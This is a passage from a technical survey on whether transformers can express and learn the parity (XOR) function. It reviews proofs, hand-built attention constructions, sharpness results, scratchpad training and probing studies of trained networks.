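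Kane proved that such a polynomial rarely changes sign when one bit is flipped, which gives the limit of about √n flips. The majority function is an example, since it depends on the sign of a polynomial of degree one. On 101 bits, an average of about 8 of the 101 possible single-bit flips change the majority, while all 101 change XOR.

The theorem concerns a fixed network as strings grow longer, and does not give the length at which a particular network first fails. Hsu (2026), in *Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity*, proves a more concrete limit for networks that replace the feedforward sublayer with a ratio of polynomials. For strings of n bits, the number of heads times the degree of that ratio must be at least n/4. A linear readout has degree 1, so a network that uses one needs at least 250 heads for strings of a thousand bits. Hsu also gives a version, derived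 by GPT-5.5, for ReLU networks whose outputs for odd and even strings stay a minimum distance apart.

These results depend on the feedforward sublayer having a fixed size. Hsu notes that a single head is enough if that sublayer can grow with the string. The head can average the bits to get k/n, and a perceptron with about n hidden units can compute the parity from that number.

The limit also applies only to a single pass, because repeated passes can replace the extra layers. *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) describes a one-layer transformer that had learned to tell whether the first and last symbols of a string match. The transformer solved parity without further training when each answer became part of the input to the next pass.

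### One head cannot compute XOR on two bits

In *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention*, Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026) prove that one layer of attention with h heads, no feedforward sublayer and no layer normalisation can compute XOR on h bits but not on h + 1. In their model, a query token follows the bits, and a linear readout compares a weighted sum of the attention output at that token with a threshold.

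The smallest case, one head and two bits, takes only a few lines. The head's output is a sum of weighted values divided by a sum of positive weights. Multiplying the readout's score by that positive denominator leaves its sign unchanged. What remains, including the threshold, is one number that depends on the first bit plus another that depends on the second:

| | Second bit 0 | Second bit 1 |
|---|---|---|
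| First bit 0 | a₀ + b₀ | a₀ + b₁ |
| First bit 1 | a₁ + b₀ | a₁ + b₁ |

The entries for 00 and 11 add up to a₀ + a₁ + b₀ + b₁, and so do the entries for 01 and 10. To compute XOR, the network would need positive entries for 01 and 10 and zero or negative entries for 00 and 11, so the two sums could not be equal. This holds for any embeddings, so more dimensions or more precise numbers do not help. OR and AND cause no such conflict, and a head whose output rises with the number of 1s can compute either one with a suitable threshold.

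For more heads, Rajaraman and colleagues multiply the score by all the denominators. Every term in the result is a product of h factors, each of which depends on at most one bit, so with h + 1 bits, every term is independent of at least one of them. They then add the results for all even strings and subtract those for all odd ones. Each term cancels because flipping a bit it doesn't depend on changes its sign in the sum but not its value. The total is therefore zero, whereas a network that computed XOR would give a nonzero total.

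### Different solutions with two heads

Two attention heads can compute XOR if one detects 0s and the other detects 1s. The first head gives every 0 an attention score of 1 and everything else a score of 0, and outputs its total attention on 0s. The second does the same for 1s. A single matching bit gets e/(e + 2) = 0.576 of a head's attention, and two matching bits get 2e/(2e + 1) = 0.845 between them. Because the second match adds less than the first, the two outputs sum to more when the bits differ (1.152) than when they are the same (0.845), and a threshold of 1 separates the two cases.

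The construction by Rajaraman and colleagues works for any number of bits h and uses the count k. Head j gives each 0 a weight of j/h and each 1 a weight of 1 + j/h, so its denominator is k + j. The values make its numerator αⱼ + βⱼk for any constants αⱼ and βⱼ we choose. Suitable constants make the sum of all the heads equal to

(−1)ʰ (k − ½)(k − 3/2) ⋯ (k − h + ½) / [(k + 1)(k + 2) ⋯ (k + h)].

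The denominator is always positive, and the numerator changes sign between each count and the next. For two bits, the two constructions give:

| String | Detector of 0s | Detector of 1s | Sum | Counting head 1 | Counting head 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.845 | 0 | 0.845 | 4.250 | −3.875 | 0.375 |
| 01 or 10 | 0.576 | 0.576 | 1.152 | 2.375 | −2.417 | −0.042 |
| 11 | 0 | 0.845 | 0.845 | 1.750 | −1.688 | 0.063 |

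With the detectors, a sum above 1 means the count is odd, while with the counting heads, a negative sum does. (The numbers for the counting heads exclude the query token's attention to itself, which the construction makes as small as necessary.) Unlike the detectors, which are naturally described by the symbol each responds to, the counting heads do not divide the work by symbol. They produce numbers of similar size but opposite sign, and the small difference in size determines the answer.

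Rajaraman and colleagues also give a general construction that computes any function of n bits with at most 2ⁿ heads, one for each term of a polynomial. XOR on two bits equals x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, so this construction uses three heads, one of which detects the input 11. That is more than the n heads XOR needs, but almost all functions of n bits need on the order of 2ⁿ/n² heads or more.

### What the designs have in common

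| Design | Layers | Heads per layer | Positional encoding | Attention and normalisation | Causal mask | What the network holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang and Cholak | 2 | 2 | i/n and (−1)ⁱ | softmax, layer normalisation optional | no | k/n at every position, a mark at position k |
| *A completely uniform transformer for parity* | 3 | 1 | depends only on i | softmax, no normalisation | no | a function of α/k − α/n at every position, scores that peak at position k |
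| *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* | 4 | M | depends only on i, polynomial growth | softmax, no normalisation | optional | M partial counts and their parities |
| Lookup with hard attention | 2 | 1 | j, j² and (−1)ʲ | average-hard, no normalisation | optional if the last position gives the verdict | k/n and 1/n, no mark |
| Rajaraman and colleagues, h bits | 1 | h | not used | softmax, no normalisation | makes no difference | h different functions of k |
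| Two detectors, 2 bits | 1 | 2 | not used | softmax, no normalisation | makes no difference | attention on 0s and attention on 1s |

A researcher who knew only Chiang and Cholak's network might look for a mark at position k in a trained transformer. Finding one would be informative, but its absence would not show that the transformer had failed to learn XOR, because several of these designs have no such mark. The 2025 network has scores that peak at position k, which a probe for a yes-or-no mark might miss. Networks that multiply signs, such as Llarena's variants, can also do without the count.

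An impossibility proof applies to every network that meets its assumptions, whether a person or an optimiser set the weights. The proof by Rajaraman and colleagues shows that a one-layer, attention-only network with three heads gets at least one of the 16 four-bit strings wrong, so we can reject a claim that such a network learned to compute XOR on those strings without examining its weights. If a two-head network does compute XOR on two bits, any explanation that credits only one head is wrong. Both heads' outputs must vary with the input, because a constant output could be absorbed into the threshold, leaving a one-head network, which cannot compute XOR on two bits.

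The proof about one-layer transformers may also help explain why Llarena failed to train a transformer on XOR. The transformers that learned OR and AND had one layer. If the ones that failed on XOR did too, no weights could have made them correct at every length, although weights that work up to 24 bits, the length of Llarena's longest tests, may exist. This limit does not apply to two-layer transformers, for which Chiang and Cholak wrote down weights that work.

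## Why training does not find the constructed weights

Two layers are enough to recognise the XOR language, but Chiang and Cholak could not train a two-layer transformer to do it. They gave the network the same number of layers and heads as their construction and the same fixed positional encodings, including the unusual i/n. Each vector had 16 entries, and each feedforward sublayer had 64 hidden units. They used layer normalisation with ε = 10⁻⁵ and trained with Adam, a standard optimiser, at a learning rate of 0.0003. Many other settings also failed.

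Training probably doesn't fail for lack of space at each position. The construction with layer normalisation stores 18 numbers there, but it would work with 16, because it doesn't need the two that record whether the symbol is a 0.

### Changing one weight

Chiang and Cholak next took the constructed weights, with layer normalisation and ε = 0, and varied one of them. This weight copies the 1s into dimension 6, where attention averages them to k/n. When the weight was 1, its correct value, the network had perfect accuracy and a cross-entropy of 0. Near that value, the cross-entropy rose and fell so rapidly that they thought it would be hard for gradient descent to recover the solution even after a small change.

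The swings come from the step that marks position k. If the weight is w, dimension 6 holds wk/n, and the network looks for position wk. On a string with 50 ones, a weight of 1.01 sends it to position 50.5, which doesn't exist. The three ReLU units then split the mark between the two nearest positions, 50 and 51. One is even and the other odd, so their contributions to the score cancel. For a string of 99 bits and the version without layer normalisation:

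| Weight w | Position sought | Where the mark falls | Score, relative to the correct score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | all on 50 | 1 |
| 1.005 | 50.25 | 3/4 on 50, 1/4 on 51 | 0.5 |
| 1.01 | 50.5 | half on 50, half on 51 | 0 |
| 1.02 | 51 | all on 51 | −1 |
| 1.04 | 52 | all on 52 | 1 |

At w = 1.01, the network gives the right answer for strings with fewer than 50 ones and the wrong answer for those with more, so accuracy on random strings of this length drops to about half. At w = 1.02, nearly every answer is wrong. With ε = 0, the last normalisation also means the network gives its wrong answers with high confidence. Longer strings leave less room for error. With 500 ones, a weight 0.1% too large moves the count by half a position.

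An optimiser that starts far from w = 1 has a different problem, because the average loss there has almost no slope to guide it towards the solution. As w rises from 0 to 1, the network's classification of a string with 50 ones changes 50 times. Strings with other numbers of ones change at other values of w, so well away from 1 the changes in loss mostly cancel when training averages over a batch.

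For comparison, *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* describes a single attention head for the majority function that averages the bits and subtracts ½ + 1/(2n), where n is now the number of bits. For even n, the result is positive exactly when there are more 1s than 0s. (For odd n, subtracting ½ alone is enough.) If the averaging weight is 2% too large, this network misclassifies only the 100-bit strings with exactly 50 ones, about 8% of the total. The XOR network starts from the same average, but that average has to be accurate everywhere rather than only near one half.

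### Sensitivity of three functions

Sensitivity, the number of single-bit flips that change the output, puts this difference into numbers. Researchers often add a third function to the comparison, FIRST, which accepts every string that begins with a 1. On strings of 100 bits:

| Function | Sensitivity of each string | Average |
|---|---|---|
| XOR | 100 for every string | 100 |
| Majority | 50 for strings with 50 ones, 51 for strings with 51 ones, 0 for all others | about 8 |
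| FIRST | 1 for every string | 1 |

Only about 16% of strings have 50 or 51 ones, so majority has low average sensitivity even though some of its strings are quite sensitive.

We can write any function of bits as a weighted sum of XORs, each over some subset of the positions. If outputs are +1 and −1, the function's average sensitivity is the average size of those subsets, with each subset counted in proportion to its squared weight. A function with low average sensitivity is therefore mostly a sum of XORs over a few bits each.

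### Sharp and isolated solutions

Hahn and Rofin prove that the fragility of Chiang and Cholak's weights is unavoidable. They define sharpness as the average squared change in a network's output after a random change of fixed size to all its weights except the positional encodings. For a transformer that computes XOR with outputs of +1 and −1, however small the change to the weights, the sharpness is close to 1 or higher on long enough strings. The altered network is then about as far from XOR as a network that outputs 0 for every string, which has a squared error of exactly 1.

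The proof goes through layer normalisation:

1. To overcome the limit in Hahn's lemma on long strings, layer normalisation has to magnify the effect of one flipped bit, and it can do so only by dividing by a very small standard deviation.
2. A random change to the weights includes a change to the bias just before the normalisation, which adds random numbers to the vector. The standard deviation stays tiny only if these numbers almost exactly cancel the differences between the vector's entries. In a vector with many entries, that is very unlikely.
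3. For most strings and all their one-bit neighbours, the altered network therefore magnifies differences much less, and its average sensitivity grows more slowly than the length.
4. A function whose sensitivity grows that slowly cannot stay close to XOR.

Chiang and Cholak's network illustrates the second step. For a 99-bit string, its score before normalisation is about 0.00015. A stray bias of 0.001 added to that score would outweigh it and make the network accept every string.

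The theorem requires vectors with more than 12 entries per layer, a condition most transformers meet. A change to the weights, however small, can make the network fail on long enough strings, though at any fixed length a small enough change is harmless. Hahn and Rofin acknowledge that the result is asymptotic, covers only encoders, and describes the loss landscape (the loss as a function of the weights) but not the path that training takes through it.

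Their experiments show the effect at short lengths. They trained two-layer, two-head transformers with 128-entry vectors. They used a separate network for each length from 4 to 30 bits and ten random starts per function. They discarded runs that didn't converge and added random noise to the weights of the rest. For XOR, sharpness rose by about 0.05 with each extra bit and was near 1 at 30 bits. It rose by 0.0018 per bit for majority and 0.00006 for FIRST.

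Transformers can learn XOR on short strings of one fixed length. Hahn and Rofin followed 39 converged runs at 25 bits and found that the loss fell to zero suddenly, just as sharpness jumped. With their standard settings, each network saw at most 10.2 million of the 33.6 million possible strings during training, so it could not have succeeded by memorisation alone. Because they discarded the failed runs, their measurements describe the solutions but not how often training reaches one.

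Training also seems to reach flatter solutions when more than one solution fits the data. Hahn and Rofin generated random functions of 10 bits, trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings, and used the models' predictions to fill in the rest. The completed functions had lower average sensitivity than the originals. New transformers trained on the completed functions also ended up in flatter regions than those trained on the originals. If the same tendency holds for XOR, a transformer that sees only some of its strings would learn a function less sensitive than XOR.

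### How much of weight space computes XOR

Kövér and colleagues ask how much of the space of possible weights each function occupies. They look at a function's whole sensitivity profile, which gives the number of strings at each level of sensitivity. For five-bit strings, the profiles are easy to write out:

| Function | Strings with sensitivity 0 | Other strings |
|---|---|---|
| XOR | 0 | 32 with sensitivity 5 |
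| Majority | 12 | 20 with sensitivity 3 |
| FIRST | 0 | 32 with sensitivity 1 |

In this analysis, a string counts as recognised only if its score lies at least a fixed margin from zero. This excludes networks whose confidence in correct answers shrinks towards zero. If ε is positive and the weights stay within fixed limits, the number of different functions that one architecture can compute with this margin has an upper bound that does not depend on string length. But there are 4.3 billion functions of five bits, and the number grows very rapidly with length.

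With ε = 0, the ceiling disappears, and the main theorem concerns strings with sensitivity 0. If a transformer has L layers and vectors of D entries, then for almost every choice of weights it has at least

N^((D − 1)/(2L) − 5)

such strings at every sufficiently large length N. XOR has none, so the weights that recognise it at all lengths form a set of measure zero. A line on a wall is a set of this kind. The line exists, but a dart thrown at random has zero probability of landing exactly on it.

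A random transformer has strings with sensitivity 0 with probability 1, whereas a randomly chosen function of many bits has at least one with a probability of only about 63%. The transformer's preference for insensitive strings therefore does not simply reflect which functions are common.

Kövér and colleagues drew 500 random transformers for each of four ways of setting the initial weights and tested them on 100-bit strings. In all four cases, the vast majority of strings had a sensitivity of 0 or close to it. They then trained transformers on 10,000 strings of the same length. Every network trained on majority or FIRST learned it perfectly. The networks trained on XOR had more sensitive strings than random networks do, but never reached the correct sensitivity profile.

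Hahn and Rofin's successful networks were also trained on more examples, up to 10.2 million instead of 10,000. The 25-bit and 100-bit results therefore differ in the amount of training data as well as in length.

### The puzzle of FIRST

The theorem rules out FIRST as well as XOR, because FIRST also has no strings with sensitivity 0, yet every network learned FIRST at 100 bits. Kövér and colleagues explain that their result applies only to sufficiently long strings. In a rough calculation for Hahn and Rofin's architecture, with D = 128 and L = 2, the formula gives N^26.75 strings. At 100 bits, this is about 10⁵³, far more than the 10³⁰ strings that exist. The bound cannot hold below 206 bits, and this threshold is higher for wider networks.

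The theorem cannot explain why training fails on XOR at 100 bits, because it applies equally to XOR and FIRST, while the training results for the two languages differ. Their average sensitivity also differs, at 100 for XOR and 1 for FIRST, which favours Hahn and Rofin's explanation at practical lengths.

Long strings are still a problem for transformers on FIRST. Chiang and Cholak trained transformers on FIRST with strings of 10, 30, 100 or 300 symbols and tested them on strings of 1,000. None of the four groups was perfect, and those trained on length 10 did hardly better than chance. A one-layer network that they describe as a thought experiment may explain why. The first bit gets an attention score of c and every other position gets 0, so the first bit has e^c times the weight of any other position, but the combined weight of the others grows with the length of the string. The network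 is right on every string of a given length only if e^c is greater than the number of bits. With c = 5, it is right on all strings of up to 148 bits but wrongly rejects a 1 followed by 148 zeros.

Multiplying the attention scores by log n fixed this. The networks then learned FIRST from any of the four training lengths and made no errors at length 1,000. The scaling helps because FIRST needs one position to stand out more strongly as the string grows. At least in the first layer, it doesn't help with XOR, which needs every position to matter, because Hahn and Rofin's theorem still applies there.

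### From random weights to trained ones

Kövér and colleagues call functions such as XOR "provably unlearnable", but their proof is about randomly drawn weights, and training changes the weights. To extend the argument to training, they compare it to Bayesian inference, which starts from a distribution over weights and reweights it according to the data. A set of weights that starts with zero probability keeps zero probability after reweighting. They acknowledge that training is not exactly Bayesian inference, but cite work that connects a network's ability to generalise with the volume of weights that compute the target function.

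Optimisers often approach sets of measure zero, so the fact that the constructed weights have measure zero does not by itself explain why training misses them. For example, when we fit y = wx to data from y = 2x, the only correct value, w = 2, has measure zero among the real numbers. Gradient descent still approaches it easily, because values near 2 are nearly right and the loss decreases towards it. XOR is hard because, on long strings, weights near the correct ones are not nearly right.

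The solutions have zero volume only when the network must work at every length. At a fixed length, a network that answers all strings correctly with some margin will normally still do so after a small enough change to its weights, so the solutions fill a region with some volume. Training can land in such a region, as it did at 25 bits. Hahn and Rofin's results suggest that the region around each solution shrinks as strings get longer, and there is little reason to expect a network that has found a solution for one length to be close enough to the exact weights to work at another.

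### Supplying the intermediate steps

The most reliable way to make XOR learnable is to have the network output intermediate results in a scratchpad, or chain of thought. It outputs the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on, and each answer becomes part of the input for the next step. Every step then depends on only two bits, the previous answer and the next symbol, so its sensitivity is at most 2 however long the string is. Hahn and Rofin trained a transformer this way and found that sharpness stayed low even at lengths of about 300.

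Feeding the answers back is essential. Adriaensen and Maene's transformers had the same targets but had to compute each one from the bits alone, and they failed on long strings. Without the earlier answers, the hundredth target was still a function with sensitivity 100.

Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, derive upper bounds on the error with a scratchpad and in a single pass. The bound grows roughly in proportion to the length with a scratchpad, and exponentially without one. A bound that becomes too large to be useful does not prove that training fails, so this result explains the success of the scratchpad better than the failure of the single pass.

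Training can also remove the steps once they are no longer needed. In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) study a related task in which the answer is the XOR of k bits at hidden positions. They arrange the computation as a tree. Each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, as in Llarena's multiplying networks. The network multiplies these values in pairs, then multiplies the results in pairs, until one number remains. For 0111, the pairs give (+1)(−1) = −1 and (−1)(−1) = +1, and their product is −1, so the number of 1s is odd.

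In the first stage of training, the network sees every intermediate result and learns to compute each from the two below it. Each later stage hides another level of the tree, so another layer has to compute the missing results. Huang and colleagues prove that log₂ k stages of one gradient step each are enough for k bits, so eight bits take three steps. They also prove that the number of examples needed grows only polynomially with the length. The trained network gives its answer in a single pass.

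The proof depends on many hand-built parts. The feedforward sublayer is a fixed function that turns the average of two bits into their product, so the network does not have to learn XOR on two bits. A special mask controls which levels of the tree each position can attend to, and the training procedure rounds the attention parameters to whole numbers after each step. The network learns only which two positions to combine. It needs log₂ k layers, so no single network of this design works for every length.

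Huang and colleagues contrast this with a theorem that gradient methods cannot solve the hidden-subset task efficiently without intermediate steps. The theorem averages over all possible subsets. It does not apply to the XOR language, where the subset is always the whole string, so the explanation for the failure there still depends on sharpness.

*Learning through Internalization* (2026) has a similar proof for a simplified one-layer transformer. The transformer's activation function equals 0 at even integers and 1 at odd integers, much like the cosine unit that lets a perceptron compute XOR with one hidden unit, so training again only has to find the relevant bits. The one-layer limit does not apply because that limit assumes ordinary ReLU units.

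### Rare weights as stand-ins

By Hahn and Rofin's theorem, any ordinary transformer that computes XOR on long strings is fragile, including any that training might find. Fragility alone is therefore not a reason to reject Chiang and Cholak's construction as a model of learned networks. Such weights are rare mostly because of the function they compute, so their rarity is not evidence about which of several mechanisms a successful network would use.

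There is no reason to expect training to end up near one particular set of weights. Lintilhac and Shaikh tested this on an easier family of functions, weighted sums of XORs that each cover at most five bits. They hard-coded a transformer for each function and trained others on the same functions. The learned solutions had about a hundredth of the sharpness and overall weight size of the constructed ones.

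Lintilhac and Shaikh also examined some small trained networks, with about 1,000 parameters. In most of them, the attention weights picked out the groups of bits in the target function, as the construction does. One had also learned a feedforward function that rose and fell with the count, much like the constructed one. But they stress that learned solutions often differ in kind from their construction and that "close matches like this are rare". A constructed network used as a stand-in for a trained one can therefore combine the same bits without combining them in the same way.

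Chiang and Cholak's hand-built network for FIRST is correct at every length because the values at every position except the first symbol's are exactly zero. Training starts from random embeddings and is unlikely to produce exact zeros, so Chiang and Cholak conclude that it cannot learn this solution. It instead finds one that works at the training length but fails on longer strings. This failure is the learned network's most important weakness, and a prediction based on the constructed network would have missed it.

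Lintilhac and Shaikh's use of their construction does not require the learned network to resemble it. They assume only that the learned network is at least as flat as the constructed one and that its weights are no larger. Their measurements support this assumption, and they derive a limit on the learned network's error from it. Claims about mechanism, however, need to be tested on a network that has learned the task. Hahn and Rofin's 25-bit networks are good candidates because they have two layers and two heads, like Chiang and Cholak's. Hahn and Rofin measured the networks' sharpness, weight sizes and normalisation factors, but these measurements don't show whether the networks count. Probing the networks for k/n, and then changing it, would show whether they do.

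## Transformers that do learn a form of XOR

Transformers can learn XOR when the task is easier than recognising the whole language. The answer may depend on only two or three bits of a long input, or the training examples may give the right answer after every symbol. Researchers have studied the internals of some of these trained networks, so those networks can be compared with the constructed ones.

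### Two relevant bits among many

Sparse XOR is the hidden-subset task described earlier, with two relevant bits in a string of d bits. Flipping a single bit changes the answer only if it is one of those two, so the sensitivity is 2 for any d.

Han and Ghoshdastidar (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse XOR with Polylogarithmic Parameters*, trained a one-layer transformer with two heads on this task. They write bits as +1 and −1, so XOR is minus the product of the two relevant bits. Each position has a fixed random vector of m entries as its key, and the value there is the bit itself. A head's attention therefore depends on where a bit is, but not on whether it is a 0 or a 1. With γᵢ and γ̃ᵢ for the two heads' attention weights, the network outputs

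f(x) = −(Σ γᵢxᵢ)(Σ γ̃ᵢxᵢ).

Training changes only the two query vectors, one per head. The network gives the right answer only if each head puts all its attention on a different one of the two relevant bits. If both heads split their attention evenly between the two bits, the output is correct when the bits are equal, but it is 0 instead of 1 when they differ.

Suppose the relevant bits are at positions 1 and 2. Averaged over all strings, the product of the output and the right answer is γ₁γ̃₂ + γ₂γ̃₁. More attention from the first head to position 1 (γ₁) therefore helps in proportion to the second head's attention to position 2 (γ̃₂). At the start, every weight is about 1/d, so the useful part of the gradient is only about 1/d². Han and Ghoshdastidar compensate with a learning rate of m^(3/2)d². They also initialize the second head's query vector to the exact negative of the first's. If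 the first head attends slightly more to position 1 than to position 2, the second then attends slightly more to position 2, and training amplifies both differences.

They prove that if m is at least (log d)⁴, a single gradient step, computed over all strings, is enough with high probability. The remaining error shrinks towards zero as d grows.

In the main experiment, strings had 30 bits, the relevant bits were at positions 2 and 10, and the position vectors had 20 entries. The prescribed learning rate was therefore about 80,000. In almost all of 50 runs, the error converged within the first few passes through the data, and each head put nearly all its attention on a different relevant bit. With a more usual learning rate of 2, the heads reached the same state gradually. When either of two simpler functions replaced softmax, about half or more of the runs never converged.

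The trained heads match each query to the key of one relevant position, as a person would design them to do. But the architecture left them little else to learn. The final multiplication is fixed and computes XOR once the heads have found the right bits, much as in Llarena's multiplying transformer. The architecture also rules out the hand-built pair of heads that detect 0s and 1s, because attention cannot depend on the symbol.

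Han and Ghoshdastidar also tried a trainable output layer on the XOR of three bits, using a network with six heads and a two-layer perceptron in place of the fixed product. This network learned the task in some runs with 40-bit strings, but with 100-bit strings it converged only when the position vectors had 90 entries. A three-headed network with the fixed product learned quickly at both lengths. The main result is therefore good evidence that softmax attention can find the relevant bits, but little evidence about whether a transformer will learn to combine them.

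The paper's main claim is that this transformer needs only a power of log d parameters, while a perceptron needs a number at least proportional to d. With natural logarithms, though, (log d)⁴ is about 134 at 30 bits and stays above d until about 5,500 bits. The experiments succeeded with much smaller vectors than the theorem requires.

### A rule with one case missing

Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, trained a transformer to compute the XOR of three bits at a time. The bits are cells in a cellular automaton, a row of binary cells that all update together according to a fixed rule. Under Rule 150, each cell's new value is the XOR of its left neighbour, itself and its right neighbour. Gray withheld one of the eight possible three-cell patterns by ignoring the training error at every cell where it occurred.

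The patterns most similar to the missing one give the opposite output. If 111 is missing, for example, the right output is 1, but 110, 101 and 011 all give 0. Gray proves that nearest-neighbour voting, several kernel methods and decision trees fail on the missing pattern for this reason.

The transformer gets indirect evidence about the missing outputs because it predicts four steps in a row, and each prediction becomes the input to the next step. A wrong value in one cell reverses the XOR for three cells at the next step, and most of those cells count towards the error. Gray checked that this evidence is sufficient. One step doesn't determine any of the missing outputs, but two steps on a row of 101 cells give about 31 equations for about 12.5 unknowns, which is enough to find them all.

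The transformers had two layers with four heads each. Gray counted a run as successful if it reached at least 70% accuracy on the missing pattern. With Gray's pattern numbers written in binary, the results were:

| Missing pattern | Successes after 50 epochs | Successes after 220 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 001 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 010 | 4 of 10 | not rerun |
| 011 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
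| 100 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 101 | 4 of 10 | not rerun |
| 110 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 111 | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| All | 8 of 80 | 47 of 60 |

Accuracy on the missing pattern typically stayed near 0%, rather than the 50% expected from guessing, until accuracy on the other patterns passed about 85%. So the networks first gave the missing pattern the same answer as similar patterns, and later switched to the right one. The best runs reached 100%.

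Gray then changed how predictions feed into later steps. (The paper calls this feedback unrolling, but it has nothing to do with Llarena's method.) This comparison used a different rule, which combines XOR with AND and OR and has 32 patterns, eight of them missing:

| Input to the next step | Successful runs | Mean accuracy on missing patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted probabilities | 10 of 10 | 96.7% |
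| Predictions rounded to 0 or 1 | 1 of 10 | 65.5% |
| None, one step only | 0 of 10 | 63.1% |

Always guessing the more common output would score 62.5%, so the network learned nothing useful about the missing patterns from training on single steps. Rounding made success rare, but on another rule 10 of 60 runs with rounding still recovered a pattern that had misleading neighbours.

### What the trained rule-learners compute inside

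For two Rule 150 networks with perfect accuracy on the missing pattern, Gray fitted a polynomial to the outputs. The exact polynomial for XOR on three bits is

L + C + R − 2LC − 2LR − 2CR + 4LCR.

The fitted coefficients of the product terms ranged from −25.3 to +46.1, roughly in the ratio −2 to 4. Gray reports zero fitting error, but the polynomial has eight coefficients, so it could match any outputs for the eight patterns. It describes the function the network computes, but not how the network computes it. Gray accepts this and cites Méloux and colleagues on the many circuits that can compute the same function.

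Removing layers and training probes tell us more. When Gray set the first layer's contribution to zero, accuracy on the missing pattern fell to 20.5% in one network and 13.1% in the other. Without the second layer, it was 0% in both. This is a crude intervention, since the remaining layer receives inputs unlike any it had in training. Linear probes gave:

| Quantity | Embedding | After first layer | After second layer |
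|---|---|---|---|
| Left neighbour | 51.6% | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| The cell itself | 100% | 100% | 99.2% |
| Right neighbour | 51.5% | 75.3% | 75.8% |
| XOR of all three | 51.6% | 56.8% | 98.4% |

Gray concludes that the first layer fetches the neighbours' bits and the second computes XOR. Gray also built a transformer block by hand that can compute any rule on three cells, and describes the trained networks as dividing the work in the same way. In the hand-built block, one head copies the left neighbour and another copies the right neighbour, each into its own dimensions. The feedforward sublayer then looks up the answer instead of counting, using a separate unit for each pattern. For Rule 150, four units are enough, one each for 100, 010, 001 and 111.

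A probe on that block would read each neighbour almost perfectly, but in the trained network the accuracy is only 75%. The trained network may be adding the neighbours together. If a hidden state contains only the number of 1s among the two neighbours, a probe for the left one is always right when they match and right half the time when they differ, which averages to 75%. That number is all XOR needs. The trained network would then be closer to the counting perceptron than to Gray's own construction. A probe for the number of 1s would be a simple test.

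The individual units do not settle the matter either. One unit in the second layer had an average activation of 1.00 when the XOR was 1 and 0.00 when it was 0. These averages are consistent with a unit that responds to all four odd patterns, but also with one that responds strongly to just one of them, like the units in the hand-built block.

### Long strings with an answer after every symbol

The XOR language depends on every bit, rather than only two or three. Transformers have learned XOR on strings of 100 symbols, but with more feedback in training than one label per string. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers to output an automaton's state after every symbol. They tried 19 automata, including the two-state machine for XOR. On each, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new strings from the same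 distribution, though training was unstable and many runs did worse.

The networks of Kövér and colleagues failed on XOR at the same length. Liu and colleagues used up to a million strings, compared with Kövér's 10,000, provided an answer for every prefix, and reported only their best runs. The answers for the shortest prefixes depend on just a few bits, which may have made the start of training easier. Such answers aren't enough by themselves, since the one-layer transformers of Adriaensen and Maene had similar targets and still failed on long strings.

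Liu and colleagues also describe a one-layer construction for XOR, similar to Hsu's single-head design. Attention counts the 1s, and a feedforward sublayer whose width grows with the string's length computes the parity. A trained network that works this way has to learn separately whether each total is odd, so it should make mistakes on totals that were rare in training.

In the training strings, each symbol was a 1 with probability one half, so a string of 100 symbols almost always had between 25 and 75 ones. On test strings with a different share of 1s, accuracy fell as the share moved away from one half, and Liu and colleagues traced the errors to unfamiliar numbers of 1s. An LSTM remained perfectly accurate. There is no obvious reason why a network that combined the symbols in pairs, then pairs of pairs, would fail on strings of a familiar length just because they contained an unusual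 number of 1s. The errors are therefore decent evidence that the networks counted, but the evidence is behavioural. Liu and colleagues did not look for the count in the hidden states, and they say explicitly that they do not claim the learned networks match their constructions.

Accuracy dropped sharply on longer strings. Randomly shifting the position numbers during training, so that the training data covered every position in the test, helped but did not solve the problem. Accuracy became perfect only when the network output the intermediate states and its attention favoured recent symbols.

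### Parity inside a harder task

*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) examines a harder task that contains XOR. A network reads a series of instructions for reordering three or five objects and has to output the current order after each one. Any reordering can be broken into swaps, and it is odd or even according to the number of swaps. The combined effect of a series is odd exactly when an odd number of its reorderings are odd. If we write 1 for each odd reordering and 0 for each even one, the series whose combined effect is odd form the XOR language.

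They trained GPT-2 and Pythia language models, some with their original training and some from scratch, on sequences of 100 reorderings. The networks learned one of two mechanisms:

- Some combined neighbouring reorderings, then combined the results, so that each layer covered about twice as many steps as the one before. Seven doublings are enough for 100 steps.
- Others worked out the parity of the whole series in early layers and used the doubling method for the rest of the answer. Three objects have six possible orders, three odd and three even, so parity alone rules out half of them.

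Theorists had already used the doubling method as a construction to show what transformers can express. By studying trained networks, Li and colleagues found the version that starts with parity, and they know of no earlier proposal for it.

Some of the evidence that parity is computed early comes from interventions. The researchers changed the first reordering in a series, ran the network, and restored the original hidden states at earlier positions in a chosen layer. In the parity-first networks, doing this in the middle layers recovered part of the original answer but left its parity wrong. The final position evidently already contained the parity of the altered series, so restoring the other positions could not correct it.

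These networks also had attention heads that gave more attention to odd reorderings than to even ones. With three objects, the difference was significant for one head at about 90% of the series lengths tested. In the networks that used only doubling, the highest figure for any head was about 3%.

Chiang and Cholak's first head also supplies a count of the 1s, but it attends equally to every position. The trained heads attended almost exclusively to odd reorderings. If those all have the same value, an average over them alone is the same for one as for ten, which is the weakness seen in Llarena's OR transformer. The count must come from the little attention that falls elsewhere, or from values that differ, for example by position. Li and colleagues do not trace this step, but they show that different heads cover different parts of a series, one near the middle and another towards the end.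 This is a little like the four-layer construction that adds up several partial counts, but that construction splits the string by remainders rather than into stretches.

In some of the doubling networks, a linear probe could not recover the parity from any layer, even though the networks output the right order, which determines the parity. A failed linear probe is therefore poor evidence that a network lacks the information.

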